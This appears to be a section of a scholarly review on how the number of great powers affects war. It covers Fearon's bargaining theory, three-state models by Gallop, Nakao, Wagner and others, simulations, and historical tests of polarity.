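*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the cost of fighting. Suppose two people can share \$100 if they agree on a split. Either can start a fight instead, which costs each \$20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. A fight is then worth \$50 − \$20 = \$30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than \$30.

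As in Powell's model, state A expects *p* − *c*ᴬ from war, where *p* is its chance of winning and *c*ᴬ its cost as a share of what is in dispute. State B expects 1 − *p* − *c*ᴮ. A therefore prefers any share above *p* − *c*ᴬ to fighting, and B prefers letting A have any share below *p* + *c*ᴮ to fighting. The bargaining range between these limits has width *c*ᴬ + *c*ᴮ, which is positive whenever war costs anything. If A grows stronger, the range moves in A's favour but does not shrink.

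This result depends on three assumptions. The states know that there is one true probability of victory, even if they disagree about what it is. They do not enjoy gambling. And they can divide the issue finely enough for some settlement to fall within the range. Given these assumptions, Fearon argues, a state's expected gain from war and the lack of a world government to stop it explain little, because even when both are true, the two sides could have agreed to a settlement that matched the war's likely result and avoided the losses from fighting.

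Fearon finds two convincing reasons why they might fail to agree. One is private information. If both people in the example are sure they will win, each expects \$80 from a fight, and no split of \$100 can satisfy them. Rational leaders can disagree in this way only if at least one of them knows something the other does not, such as a battle plan or what a third state intends to do. The two states could share what they know, but each can get better terms by exaggerating its strength or resolve, so neither has much reason to believe the other.

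The other reason is a commitment problem. Suppose A's chance of winning will soon rise permanently from 50 to 80 per cent, and fighting would lower each side's payoff by 0.1. B can expect 0.4 from fighting now. Once A is stronger, it will accept no less than 0.7, which leaves B with at most 0.3. Both would do better than fighting now if A kept a promise never to take more than 0.55, but A would later gain by breaking it. If B cares much more about the long run than about the next few years, it may fight now. This is a more exact form of Copeland's argument about declining states.

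Fearon also considers issues that states cannot divide, but doubts that many are indivisible by nature. States can compensate one another with money or concessions on other matters. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute over who should take the Spanish throne. The rival candidates could in principle have taken turns, but the conventions of the time made that unworkable.

Lake and Wan (2025) report in *Paradigm Shift* that, in widely used textbooks, this way of thinking has replaced the older view that a state's desire for gain was enough to explain a war. They read Waltz's point about miscalculation among several powers as an early argument about information. On that reading, more powers make a bargain harder to find, but one still exists.

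### One policy for three states

Gallop (2016), in *More dangerous than dyads*, argues that with three states there may be no bargain they all prefer to war. In the model, three states dispute a policy, represented by a point on a line. Each state has an ideal point, the policy it likes best. These points are 0 for state 1, *s*₂ for state 2, and *s*₃, the furthest along the line, for state 3. Each state also has a strength *k* and a cost of war *c*. A state's payoff is 1, minus the distance between the final policy and its ideal point, minus *c* if it fights.

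The game has three steps:

1. A neutral rule proposes a policy. If any policies would keep the peace, the rule picks the median of them. If none would, it proposes state 2's ideal point.
2. At the same moment, each state either accepts the proposal or attacks one of the others. If all accept, the proposal takes effect.
3. If only two states are at war, the third decides whether to join.

A state's chance of winning is its share of the combined strength of those fighting, so state 1 beats state 2 with probability *k*₁/(*k*₁ + *k*₂). If all three fight, each fights for itself. The winner sets the policy at its own ideal point, and a state that stayed out must accept that policy. Every state knows all the numbers, and a settlement is binding, so neither of Fearon's two problems can arise. To make peace as likely as possible, Gallop also used the neutral rule instead of letting one state make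 the offer.

Suppose three equally strong states have ideal points of 0, 0.5 and 1 and war costs of 0.125, 0.5 and 0.1. We assume for now that a state left out of a war cannot join it.

If state 1 attacks state 2, the policy is equally likely to end up at 0 or 0.5, which is 0.25 from state 1's ideal point on average. With its cost of 0.125, state 1 expects to lose 0.375, so it rejects any policy above 0.375. If state 3 attacks state 1, the policy will end up at 0 or 1, which is 0.5 from state 3's ideal point on average. With its cost of 0.1, state 3 expects to lose 0.6, so it rejects any policy below 0.4. No policy is acceptable to both states.

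Each pair of states could still reach an agreement if the third state did not exist. The table shows the policies that both states in each pair prefer to fighting each other.

| Pair | Acceptable policies |
|---|---|
| States 1 and 2 | 0 to 0.375 |
| States 1 and 3 | 0.4 to 0.625 |
| States 2 and 3 | 0.65 to 1 |

The three ranges do not overlap, and the states can have only one policy. In a dispute between two states, both compare an offer with the expected result of the same war, so their costs always leave room for agreement. With three states, state 1 compares the offer with a war against state 2, whose average result is 0.25, while state 3 compares it with a war against state 1, whose average result is 0.5. The two costs together have to cover the difference of 0.25, and here they come to only 0.225. In general, states 1 and 3 cannot both be satisfied when

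*c*₁ + *c*₃ < *s*₃*k*₃/(*k*₁ + *k*₃) − *s*₂*k*₂/(*k*₁ + *k*₂).

This is most likely when state 3 is strong and its ideal point is far from the others.

### When the third state can join

Now suppose the state left out of a war can join it. If states 1 and 2 fight and state 3 stays out, the policy will be 0.75 from state 3's ideal point on average. If state 3 joins, the average distance falls to 0.5, so it is better off even with the 0.1 loss from fighting. If state 1 attacked state 2, it would therefore face a three-way war, with an expected loss of 0.625 instead of 0.375, so it now accepts any policy up to 0.625.

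State 3's lower limit stays at 0.4 because state 1 would join a war between states 2 and 3. Against state 2 alone, state 3 would expect to lose only 0.35, so it could insist on a policy of at least 0.65. With state 1 in the war, its expected loss rises to 0.6, the same as in a war against state 1. Every policy from 0.4 to 0.625 therefore keeps the peace. Adding a third state could rule out agreement, but that state's readiness to fight makes agreement possible again.

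When the states are equally strong and their ideal points are evenly spaced, the model always has a peaceful settlement, whatever the costs. In another of Gallop's examples, no peaceful settlement exists. State 2 is three times as strong as each of the others, and its ideal point is 0.1, close to state 1's. State 3's ideal point is still 1, and states 1 and 3 each have a cost of 0.1. State 3 would join a war between the other two but would win only one time in five. State 1 therefore expects to lose only 0.36 by attacking state 2, so it rejects any policy above 0.36. State 3 still rejects any policy below 0.4, so no policy is acceptable to both.

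State 1 would attack state 2, which it almost agrees with, because whichever of the two wins will set a policy that state 1 likes. The war would keep state 3 from having much influence over the decision. This makes sense only because one war settles the policy for good. If state 3 could fight the winner afterwards, state 1 would have much less to gain from attacking state 2.

States 1 and 2 would more naturally fight together. Gallop examines this in an extension that gives each of two allies a bonus *α* in strength and subtracts 2*α* from the strength of the state that fights alone. With three states of strength 1 and an *α* of 0.25, each ally wins 42 per cent of the time and the lone state 17 per cent. A small bonus does not change the main result, while a very large one eliminates war. For bonuses in between, Gallop expects effective alliances to make wars rarer but larger, because a state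 with a useful ally is more willing to join.

### How often no bargain exists

Gallop ran the model on 6,888,000 combinations of ideal points, strengths and costs, and 75,051 of them, about 1.1 per cent, ended in war. The total number of combinations fits a grid with five possible costs for each state, but the range Gallop describes would give eight.

With two states, the same assumptions would produce no wars, so the 1.1 per cent of cases without a peaceful solution are enough to show that Fearon's result does not hold for every dispute among three. The figure is weak evidence of how often actual states face such a situation, because Gallop chose the range of numbers and counted every combination equally.

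War became more common as the ideal points moved further apart, rising from close to zero to about 3 per cent of cases. The rise was uneven because moving a state's ideal point away from the others can give it a reason to join a war, and so deter others from starting one. Higher war costs make a state readier to compromise but less able to deter others by threatening to join. War was somewhat less common when the states were unequal in strength than when they were equal, with its share of cases varying between roughly 0.7 and 1.3 per cent.

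Gallop illustrates the model with Israel's invasion of Lebanon in 1982. Israel wanted a friendly government there, and Syria wanted to keep Lebanon as a client. Syria could not deter Israel but would not let the invasion go unanswered. Another example is Pakistan's government, which faced American drone strikes if it left the Pakistani Taliban alone and bombings if it cooperated with the United States. These cases show how the mechanism could work but do not confirm it, because nobody has measured how the parties valued each possible settlement, and the disputes also involved considerable distrust and uncertainty.

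### Policies and divisible goods

The result applies to disputes over a common policy. Gallop shows that three states dividing a good can always reach an agreement under the same conditions. The partition of Poland was a dispute over dividing a good.

Suppose three states have strengths of 50, 30 and 20 and divide a territory in the same proportions. If the weakest attacks the middle one and the winner takes what both hold, the weakest has a 40 per cent chance of winning 50 units. Its expected holding is 20, which it already has, so the losses from fighting would leave it worse off on average. The same is true of every other pair. Two states also gain nothing by attacking the third together, unless the larger side is certain to win, as it is in the balance-of-power coalition games.

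The important difference is whether a war between two states can also decide the outcome for the third. In the territorial example, the state that stays out keeps its share. If the winner could take that share too, each of three equal states could expect half the territory by attacking one neighbour while the third stayed out. Those expectations add up to one and a half times the territory, so if war did little enough damage, no division would satisfy all three. Disputes over policy work this way, because a policy affects all three states whoever chose it.

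Krainin's *Multilateral War Bargaining* (2014) also uses a three-player model but reaches a more peaceful result than Gallop's. The players are fully informed, the game does not continue over time, and war never happens. The threat of war still determines who allies with whom. A strong ally makes it easier to threaten the outsider but demands a larger share of the alliance's gains. The two results are compatible because Krainin's allies divide a payoff, while Gallop's states have to live under one policy.

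Many great-power disputes involve both dividing something and setting a common policy. Two states that both claim a border province can divide it almost anywhere. Whether a neighbouring country may acquire nuclear weapons is closer to a common policy, because the outcome affects every state in the region. Gallop acknowledges that the model is of little use to anyone who thinks the important disputes are mainly about dividing things. The economist Debraj Ray, whom Gallop cites, had concluded that disputes over divisible goods are the more dangerous kind.

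### War on two fronts

A third state can also spread a war that begins for one of Fearon's reasons. *Rationalist Explanations for Two-Front War* (Nakao, 2020) models a central state with one rival to the west and another to the east, too far apart to fight each other. If the two disputes don't affect each other and everyone is fully informed, the central state offers each rival just enough to keep it from fighting.

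Nakao then lets the result in the west change the balance in the east. If the central state wins in the west, it can move its army east, and if it loses, it will be weaker everywhere. In the first version of the model, the central state also does not know how costly the western state would find a war, so, as in Powell's model, it makes an offer that carries some risk of war.

Suppose that the western dispute is worth 1, that each side has an even chance of winning, and that war would cost the central state 0.1. The central state knows only that the western state's cost is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 0.5. Its best offer is to give the western state 0.3. The western state refuses if its own cost is below 0.2, so there is a 40 per cent chance of war in the west.

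The eastern state must now choose whether to attack while the central state is busy or to wait and bargain later. Let *q* be its chance of winning now, *q*₁ its chance if the central state has won in the west, *q*₂ its chance if the central state has lost there, and *p* the probability that the central state wins in the west. The eastern state attacks at once if

*q* > *pq*₁ + (1 − *p*)*q*₂.

If the eastern state has a 50 per cent chance of beating the central state now, and that chance would fall to 20 per cent after a central victory in the west and rise to 60 per cent after a central defeat there, it attacks whenever *p*, the central state's chance of winning in the west, is above one quarter. Uncertainty about one state's costs in the west has then caused two wars, although the central and eastern states know everything about each other.

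This result arises partly because the central state cannot make the eastern state an offer until the western war is over. If it could, it would pay to avoid a second front. But after winning in the west it would be strong enough to take the payment back, and the eastern state would have to consider that before accepting. Nakao compares this version to the Napoleonic Wars, when Russia challenged France while French troops were tied down in Spain. The comparison is loose, since it was Napoleon who invaded Russia in 1812.

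In the second version, the eastern state needs time to mobilize, and the central state may use that time to attack in the west. It knows exactly what the western state would accept, and deliberately offers less. Let *r* be the central state's present chance of winning in the east, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ its chances after winning or losing in the west. Let *C* be the combined cost of the western war to both sides, *V* the value of the eastern dispute, and *δ* the probability that the western war ends before bargaining begins in the east. If the eastern state's cost is equally likely to take any value in a suitable range, the central state provokes a war in the west when

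*r* + *C*/(*δV*) < *pr*₁ + (1 − *p*)*r*₂.

The term *C*/(*δV*) reflects what the central state gives up by attacking. It makes the offers in this model, so in peacetime it keeps everything that both sides save by not fighting. Suppose it has a 60 per cent chance of winning in the west. Its chance of winning in the east is 50 per cent now, and would be 90 per cent after a western victory or 30 per cent after a defeat. On average, a western war would raise its chance in the east to 66 per cent. If *C* is 0.05 and *V* is 1, the central state attacks when the chance of a quick result is 50 per cent, but not when it is 25 per cent.

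This resembles Germany's plan to defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia could mobilize fully. A central state that follows such a plan fights on two fronts only if the plan fails, as Germany's did. But in the model the east is still at peace when the western war begins, whereas in 1914 Germany declared war on Russia two days before it declared war on France.

In the first version, the eastern state gives up nothing by fighting, because the central state's offers never leave it with more than it could expect from war. Nakao therefore expects an outer state to join a war more readily than a central state starts one, if the central state has most of the bargaining power.

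### Many states over time

In *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems*, Krainin and Wiseman (2016) model any number of fully informed countries. Each country's military strength changes over time, partly by chance and partly according to how much the country consumes. In this model, if countries give enough weight to the future, war is inevitable and quickly spreads to the other countries.

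In the first-strike game, by contrast, caring about the future made peace easier to keep. When relative strength can change, a state that cares about the future also has to consider that it may become weak, and that a victory today may remove a rival for good. It suffers the losses of war once, but the benefits of winning may last indefinitely, so a patient state may decide that the war is worth fighting.

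Krainin and Wiseman find that when countries are less patient, peace is easier to sustain if military strength is equal or if something preserves the existing inequalities. Both conditions reduce the danger that a country will fall behind. The number of countries has no consistent effect. This is evidence against Waltz and against Deutsch and Singer, but only within a model that leaves out most of their reasons, such as misjudging coalitions or dividing attention among several rivals.

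### Settlements that need a third state

Two-state models can also make war look more likely than it is, because they leave out settlements that only a third state makes possible. A threatened state may gain a third state's protection by giving up some of its independence. Suppose an attacker has 40 units of strength and its victim has 20, and the attacker's losses from a war would equal half the value of what it hopes to win. Against the victim alone, the attacker has a two-in-three chance of winning, so it expects to gain by attacking. If a protector with another 40 units takes the victim's side, the attacker's chance of winning falls to 40 per cent, and it does better not to attack. A model of the attacker and victim alone would predict either a war or large concessions to the attacker.

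A third state can also keep the peace by remaining independent. In 1955 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France ended their occupation of Austria, which then declared itself permanently neutral. The Soviet Union is unlikely to have agreed to leave if Austria had been about to join NATO. Two rivals can both accept a state between them as long as it joins neither, but if it united with one, the other might attack. The same state may therefore prevent a war by accepting protection in one situation and refusing it in another.

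### What a third state adds

All of these wars depend on private information or commitment problems rather than a new cause, though a third state can create such problems or spread their effects. If all states were fully informed and every promise were binding, Nakao's first war would not start, because the central state would know what the western state would accept. In Nakao's second version, the western state could promise to stay neutral, and the central state could move its army east without fighting in the west. Krainin and Wiseman's countries are already fully informed, but binding promises would let them agree not to exploit future changes in strength.

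Only Gallop's war would remain, and it also depends on the states being unable to compensate one another. In the example with the strong state 2, the three could adopt state 2's ideal policy of 0.1, with state 2 paying state 3 an amount worth 0.35 for as long as state 3 keeps the peace. All three would then prefer peace. State 3 would lose 0.55 after the payment, less than the 0.6 it would expect to lose by attacking state 1. State 2 would lose 0.35, less than the 0.5 it would lose in any war, and state 1 would lose only 0.1.

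Fearon could therefore reasonably reply to Gallop that three states in this position can settle, just as two can, if payments are possible. But Fearon concedes that governments often find such payments difficult or impossible, especially when nationalism makes concessions unpopular. In those cases, a third state can make a dispute indivisible even though each pair could have divided it. This adds to Fearon's two reasons for war, but only in a narrow set of cases.

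The third state's intentions probably matter more often. In Gallop's first example, peace depends on state 1 believing that state 3 would join a war. If state 1 puts the probability of that at *j*, it expects to lose 0.375 + 0.25*j* by attacking state 2. At a policy of 0.5, it attacks if *j* is below one half, although all three could have had peace if state 1 had known what state 3 would do.

Gallop points out that mistakes can also help states avoid war. When no bargain exists under full information, a state that overestimates its opposition may accept terms it would otherwise refuse. If state 3 did not intend to join the war, full information would leave the three states without a settlement. But state 3 accepts any policy from 0.4 upwards, and state 1 will accept 0.4 if it thinks there is at least a one-in-ten chance that state 3 would fight.

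## Do third powers deter attacks?

In Gallop's model, a state may hold back from attacking one rival because the other would join the war. In the balance-of-power games of the 1980s, the third state has a more urgent reason to join, because it will be the next target if it lets the victim be eliminated. Wagner's *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* (1986) and work by Ordeshook and colleagues published between 1986 and 1990 examine whether this motive can ensure that every state survives when nobody enforces agreements.

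### Why a state spares a weaker rival

A simple version of these games has a fixed stock of resources, which count as both wealth and military strength. The side with more resources always wins, fighting uses up no resources, and the winners take the losers' resources. Each state wants first to survive and then to own as much as it can. If there are 100 units, a state with more than 50 can defeat all the others combined.

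Suppose A has 40 units, B has 35 and C has 25. A could easily defeat C if B stayed out, but A would then have 65 units and could destroy B as well. B therefore has to fight for C, which would leave A with 40 units against 60, so A does better not to attack. B cannot conquer C either, because B would then have 60 units, and A would have to intervene to save itself. In both cases, the only bystander cannot leave the fighting to someone else.

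A and B might attack C together, but they would have to share its 25 units. A passes half the total if it takes more than 10 of them, and B does if it takes more than 15. The only way to divide all 25 that leaves both alive is 10 for A and 15 for B, and neither can make the other stop at its share. The partner that falls behind does better to switch to C's side while C still has an army.

In Wagner's account of the war, C directs its army at one attacker, and the other takes territory unopposed. As the unopposed attacker nears half of the total resources, its partner breaks off and joins C. How much C has left by then depends on how fast the unopposed attacker can seize resources and how long its partner needs to redirect its forces. Wagner's general point is that victims survive partly because their conquerors cannot stop one another from taking too much. Wagner suggests the quarrel between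 the United States and the Soviet Union over the division of Germany as a possible example.

None of this helps if the distribution is 60–25–15. The table compares what happens in each system when the bystander defends the victim.

| Attack | 40–35–25 | 60–25–15 |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks B, and C helps B | 40 against 60, so A loses | 60 against 40, so A wins |
| A attacks C, and B helps C | 40 against 60, so A loses | 60 against 40, so A wins |
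| B attacks C, and A helps C | 35 against 65, so B loses | 25 against 75, so B loses |

Both systems have three powers, but in the second, A can conquer its neighbours one at a time in either order, or both together if they ally. A third power deters an attack only if it and the defender can together match the attacker.

### Buying safety

If A and B are preparing to attack C, C can prevent the war by giving A 10 units, which makes the distribution 50–35–15 and leaves no state with an attack worth making. A now has exactly half, so any further gain would make it dominant. B and C would therefore both resist an attack by A, and A cannot win with 50 units against their combined 50. B and C cannot defeat A either. B also has to leave C alone, because a war between them would let A seize the small amount of C's land it needs to become dominant.

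To be safe, C must give a rival enough to bring that rival's total to 50 units. This takes 10 units for A but 15 for B, so C, the weakest state, does best to strengthen A, its strongest rival, up to that limit. Wagner credits Powell and Niou with pointing out that the victim loses less by making this transfer than by waiting for rescue in the middle of a war. The transfer works only if B has no time to respond. If B can make a counter-offer before it is complete, B and C both prefer to join forces against A.

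Such a bargain needs very precise measurement. If C hands over 11 units by mistake, A has 51 and can destroy both neighbours. If A's economy grows by 3 per cent a year and the others' by 1 per cent, A passes half the total within a year, and B and C have a reason to attack before it does. For reasons like these, Ordeshook and colleagues later added unequal growth, preventive war, the costs of war and geography to the theory.

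Ceding land can also make the next demand harder to refuse. When a small gain in resources greatly improves the odds of victory, a state that keeps making concessions to a single rival may end up with almost nothing. When resources affect the odds less sharply, concessions can lead to a lasting division of land.

### Systems of two to five states

Wagner found that systems of two, three, four and five states can all be stable, meaning that every state survives, even when one state's gain is always another's loss. For each number of states, there is at least one distribution of power at which nobody fights. The more durable of these peaceful distributions are unequal, such as 50–35–15. In a well-defined sense, three is the most stable number of states.

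The simple game suggests why. With two states, the stronger destroys the weaker unless they are exactly equal, because nobody else can step in. With three states and none holding more than half the units, any two can defeat the third, so every state matters to the survival of another. A fourth state may not matter to anyone's survival. At 30–28–27–15, any two of the larger states already have a majority, and the smallest cannot give any one of them a majority. The three larger states can divide it, ending with 35, 33 and 32 units, and each can still count on the other two to hold each other in check. These models call the smallest state inessential. But at 31–23–23–23, any threatened state can save itself by giving up units. A smaller one can give the largest the 19 units it needs to reach exactly half, and the largest can give a smaller one the 27 it needs. Either way, the threatened state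 keeps 4 units.

Waltz expected two of three powers to gang up on the third and share the spoils, which would leave a bipolar system. In Wagner's game model, two states could do the same, but they don't because each would then face the other alone.

C survives largely because A and B distrust each other. If they could bind themselves to split C into 10 and 15 units, they would have no reason to spare it, and Wagner concludes that a greater ability to make binding agreements may make the system less stable. In the bargaining models, binding promises prevent war, but those models are mostly about promises between a state and its possible victim. A promise between two possible attackers can make war more likely.

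Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, also found that self-interest alone can protect every state's sovereignty, but they claimed only that anarchy produces stability in at least one abstract world.

In all these games, a state can use its whole strength against one opponent. In *Conflictual Peacetime International Politics* (Özgüler 2013), each state instead divides its forces among all the others in peacetime. Özgüler says the system is in bilateral equilibrium when the two states in every pair commit equal forces against each other. With 40–35–25, the only way to do this is for A and B each to commit 25 units against the other, A and C 15, and B and C 10. With 60–25–15 there is no way, because B and C together have only 40 units to set against A's 60. The threshold is again one state holding half of the total forces.

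Four states can often match their forces in many ways. If their strengths are 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, for example, the whole system can be in balance whether the strongest directs most of its forces at the weakest or spreads them fairly evenly. The states have to settle on the same pattern without anyone to coordinate them, which may be part of why Özgüler finds this equilibrium harder to reach in a multipolar world than in a bipolar one.

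### Why a third state may stay out

In the simple game, B rescues C because B would not survive alone beside a stronger A. If the last two states can coexist, B has less reason to rescue C. Powell used a three-state model in 1999 to study which side a state chooses, and Özgüler reports his conclusion as "no general tendency to balance".

Powell's earlier two-state model helps explain how this is possible. In this example, the strengths are still 40, 35 and 25, and each state holds territory in the same proportions. Strength now determines only the chance of winning, and allies divide what they capture in proportion to their strength. If A attacks B, C has three choices.

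| C's choice | Chance that C's side wins | C's territory if it wins | C's expected territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | – | – | 25 |
| Join A | 65% | 38.5 | 25 |
| Join B | 60% | 41.7 | 25 |

All three options are worth the same to C before its losses from fighting are subtracted, so C does best to stay out. Afterwards, C will face a neighbour with 75 units of strength and 75 per cent of the territory. In Powell's two-state model, war is least likely when each state's share of territory matches its share of strength, as it would here. In Wagner's game, however, C would be eliminated under the same 75–25 distribution.

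Whether a third power will fight for a victim depends partly on how dangerous it expects the winner to be. A state protected by an ocean, or by nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike, can survive alongside a much stronger victor, so it has less need to prevent the victory. It may still intervene for other reasons, but an attacker can't assume it will have to.

### Who joins wars

The record of wars understates how willing third states are to defend a victim, because attackers choose when to attack. Suppose there are 100 occasions for attack, and a third state would defend the victim on 60 of them. If attackers foresee this, they attack only on the other 40. A historian who counts only wars will then find no balancing, although third states were ready to balance on most occasions.

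Ruggiero (2023), in *What Makes a World War?*, tries to get around this by putting the decision to attack and the decision to join in one model. In the model, one country chooses whether to attack an adversary, then the remaining countries decide whether to join without being sure what the others will do. Ruggiero fitted the model to 2,436 international disputes between 1816 and 2014. Most involved only two countries and killed nobody, but they are still informative because a dispute that stayed small reflects a country's decision not to attack or not to join.

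The estimates support the idea that third parties deter attacks. Economic ties make potential joiners less willing to fight, which makes wars smaller but makes countries more willing to start them. More countries often side with the target than with the attacker, so the attacker usually faces less opposition when fewer join. After the Cold War, however, economic ties discourage attackers as well as joiners.

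Ruggiero also finds that countries on the stronger side become more willing to fight as power becomes more unequal. Political scientists call joining the stronger side bandwagoning, and here it makes wars larger. Ruggiero leaves open that countries sometimes balance. Attackers have little incentive to start a war in which others would balance against them, so the wars that do happen are disproportionately those in which other countries join the stronger side.

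A possible war over Taiwan illustrates this deterrent effect in the model. Ruggiero estimates that the United States became more willing to fight for Taiwan between the end of the Cold War and 2014, while Russia became less willing to help China and China gradually became less willing to attack.

The finding about deterrence depends heavily on an assumption about which side neutral countries would have joined, because the records do not show this. Ruggiero assigns a neutral country to the attacker's side only if it was the attacker's formal ally or the target's strategic rival. Every other relevant neutral goes on the target's side. This rule makes potential joiners more likely to be counted as potential defenders, even though a country with no alliance may be waiting to see who wins or hoping to take something for itself.

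### Are three powers the most warlike number?

Political scientist Randall Schweller argued in *Deadly Imbalances* (1998) that three equal powers compete intensely and can never reach a stable balance, because any two can defeat the third. Building on this, Motin argues that a system of three has more pairs that can quarrel than a system of two, while each power remains as alert to threats as the superpowers were in the Cold War. It also lacks a larger system's wide choice of allies and the uncertainty that might make leaders cautious.

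Motin tested the idea on three premodern systems by counting what he calls central wars, intense conflicts that involve most of the great powers and could threaten the survival of at least one. The three systems had nine such wars in 174 years, or one every 19 years, compared with one every 35 years in bipolar systems and one every 39 in multipolar ones.

His figures for army sizes also let us compare each system with the game models. The percentages below are shares of the three powers' combined troops. They are rough because the figures do not all come from the same year.

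| System | Shares of troops | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Mediterranean, 281–202 BC | Egypt 41%, the Seleucid Empire 37%, Macedon 23% | Four central wars, and all three powers survived |
| Three Kingdoms of China, 214–264 | Wei 60%, Wu 28%, Shu 12% | Three central wars, and Wei conquered Shu |
| Northern and southern China, 535–577 | Around 575: Northern Qi 43%, Northern Zhou 36%, Chen 21% | Two central wars, and Northern Zhou conquered Northern Qi |

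The division of power in the Eastern Mediterranean was very close to 40–35–25. The system was violent by Motin's standard, since its powers went to war about once every twenty years, but stable by Wagner's, since none eliminated another. Macedon and the Seleucids agreed to divide Egypt's territories only after rebellion and a disputed succession had crippled it, and Rome then intervened.

The Three Kingdoms resemble the 60–25–15 case, where the simple game predicts the right ending but the wrong timing. In that game, Wei could have destroyed both rivals immediately. In fact it needed half a century to conquer even Shu, because Wu lay behind the Yangzi River and Shu behind mountains, and Wei had long borders to guard and unstable politics after 226. Wu and Shu also fought as allies for most of the period. After Shu fell, Wu could not restore the balance, and it fell in 280.

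The last case is harder to reconcile with Wagner's game. No power in northern and southern China had half the troops in 575, so the game predicts that Chen would rush to defend Northern Qi. Instead, Chen tried to seize some of Qi's land while Northern Zhou conquered the rest. Within a few years, Zhou's successor state had destroyed Chen too. Chen may have been too late to save Qi, in which case seizing territory was the best it could do. In Wagner's game, a rescuer must redirect its army before the victim collapses, and Qi collapsed in about a year.

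Motin finds that states rushed for spoils in the same way whenever a great power in these systems began to fall apart. He also finds that the second-strongest state started seven of the nine wars, the strongest started two and the weakest none. He argues that the second-strongest state attacks because it expects the weakest not to help the strongest, which both fear. By Wagner's reasoning, however, the weakest state should defend even the strongest state if that state's defeat would leave the second-strongest dominant.

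An example that Motin takes from Schweller illustrates the disagreement with Wagner. Three states have 9, 6 and 3 points of strength. If the two weaker states defeat the strongest and divide its strength in proportion to their own, they end up with 12 and 6. If the weakest instead helps the strongest defeat the middle state, it ends up with about 5. Motin expects the weakest to compare these gains and ally with the middle state. But in Wagner's game the two weaker states cannot win, because their combined strength only equals that of the strongest. Even if they could win, the weakest would look ahead to the next war, in which it would face a former partner twice its size and lose its 6 points.

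The assumption that fighting costs nothing also explains less of the disagreement between Wagner's and Motin's results than one might expect, because costs can discourage a rescue as well as an attack. Wagner's result requires a bystander that expects to be destroyed if it does nothing and can act in time. Motin's depends on a second power thinking the bystander will stay out or help.

It is uncertain how much more warlike three-power systems are than multipolar ones. At the multipolar rate, 174 years would bring four or five central wars on average, and nine or more would occur by chance about one time in 25. But Motin acknowledges that the almost continuous fighting among the Three Kingdoms could count as a single war. That would reduce the total from nine to seven, and seven or more would occur by chance about one time in six.

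The definition of a central war may also bias the comparison, because it requires most of the powers in a system to take part. In a system of three, any sufficiently intense war between two powers can qualify, while in a system of five at least three must fight. A war on the scale of the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 could therefore count in a system of three but not in a system of five. Tripolar systems are better compared with bipolar ones, where two powers are also enough.

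Finally, Chinese rulers in both periods wanted to reunite an empire, and the Hellenistic kings wanted to restore Alexander's, so they had reasons to fight regardless of how many rivals they faced. It would help to compare each system with the one before it in the same region, especially since northern and southern China were in a long bipolar stalemate before 534.

Motin expects China and Russia to stay together under the rule about alliances, because he regards the United States as the strongest of the three powers. Mearsheimer, by contrast, calls their partnership an anomaly.

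### Human players and simulated states

People may not think as many moves ahead as the states in these games. Douglas Van Belle ran an internet simulation for *Balance of Power and System Stability* (1998) in which seven human players competed for power. Playing online allowed many more games than a laboratory would have. Van Belle compared the distributions of power with the number of players who survived. Simple comparisons gave clear statistical results, but analyzing several factors together gave an unexpected one, so the theorems do not apply straightforwardly to human players.

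The games provide more evidence about survival than about the effect of starting with more powers. Every game started with seven players, so a system of four could appear only after three had lost everything, and by then the survivors might have gained much of their strength through conquest.

Agent-based models, which are computer simulations, can follow far more states for far longer. Each state follows fixed rules, such as attacking a neighbour that looks weaker, and the researcher observes the results. In *Machiavelli in Machina*, Stuart Bremer and Michael Mihalka (1977) put 98 states on a board of hexagons and let them form coalitions, fight and take territory. Most runs ended with one state in control of the system, and a lasting balance among several was rare, so starting with many possible defenders did not reliably prevent domination. However, these states followed simple rules and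 did not consider who would be left to threaten them after each war, as the players in Wagner's game do when they hold back from attacking.

Robert Axelrod's *A Model of the Emergence of New Political Actors* (1995) placed ten states in a circle. A state could demand tribute from a neighbour, which then paid or fought. Paying tribute and fighting on the same side both built commitment between the states involved, and clusters of committed states began to act together. The number of effective actors could therefore fall without any conquest. A state that had paid tribute could face another demand later, whereas C's single payment in the simple game ended the danger.

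In Lars-Erik Cederman's *Emergent Polarity* (1994), the number of great powers was an outcome of the simulation. Strong defences and defensive alliances sometimes made domination by a single power more likely, although one might expect them to preserve a system of several powers. These defences and alliances kept most states from growing, so when one state did overcome them and grow, no other power was large enough to stop it.

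## What the historical record shows

Unlike a simulation, history cannot be rerun with one feature changed, so tests of polarity have to compare different periods. Researchers usually measure the distribution of power or the pattern of alliances at regular intervals and check whether it correlates with the amount of fighting in the years that follow. Some studies have found more war in systems with few powers, some have found less and others have found no link, largely because they measured different things.

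### Concentration of power and number of powers

Singer himself ran one of the first large tests, with Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey. *Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War* (1972) compares how concentrated power was among the major powers with the nation-months of war that followed, from 1820 to 1965. Greater concentration was associated with more war in the nineteenth century, as defenders of the balance of power would expect, but with less war in the twentieth, as those who think a clear leader keeps the peace would expect.

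Their index divides the standard deviation of the powers' shares by the largest standard deviation possible for that number of powers. It is 0 when all shares are equal and 1 when one power has everything. The table applies it to four invented systems.

| Shares of power (%) | Number of powers | Share of the top two | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | 2 | 100% | 0 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 5 | 40% | 0 |
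| 40, 40, 7, 7, 6 | 5 | 80% | 0.41 |
| 60, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 5 | 70% | 0.50 |

The index gives two equal powers the same score as five equal powers, so it cannot test Waltz's claim on its own. The Cold War scores as concentrated only because the list of major powers also includes weaker states such as Britain and France. Wayman's measure, the share held by the top two powers, classifies the last system as bipolar even though one power is six times as strong as any other. In the actual data, the two measures mostly rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.90.

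Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War*, separated the number of major powers from the inequality among them. Both affected how often wars began, but the effect of each depended on the level of the other. Adding a power might therefore have a different effect when the powers are equal than when one is far ahead. Mansfield also found that wars were more frequent at middling levels of concentration than at either extreme.

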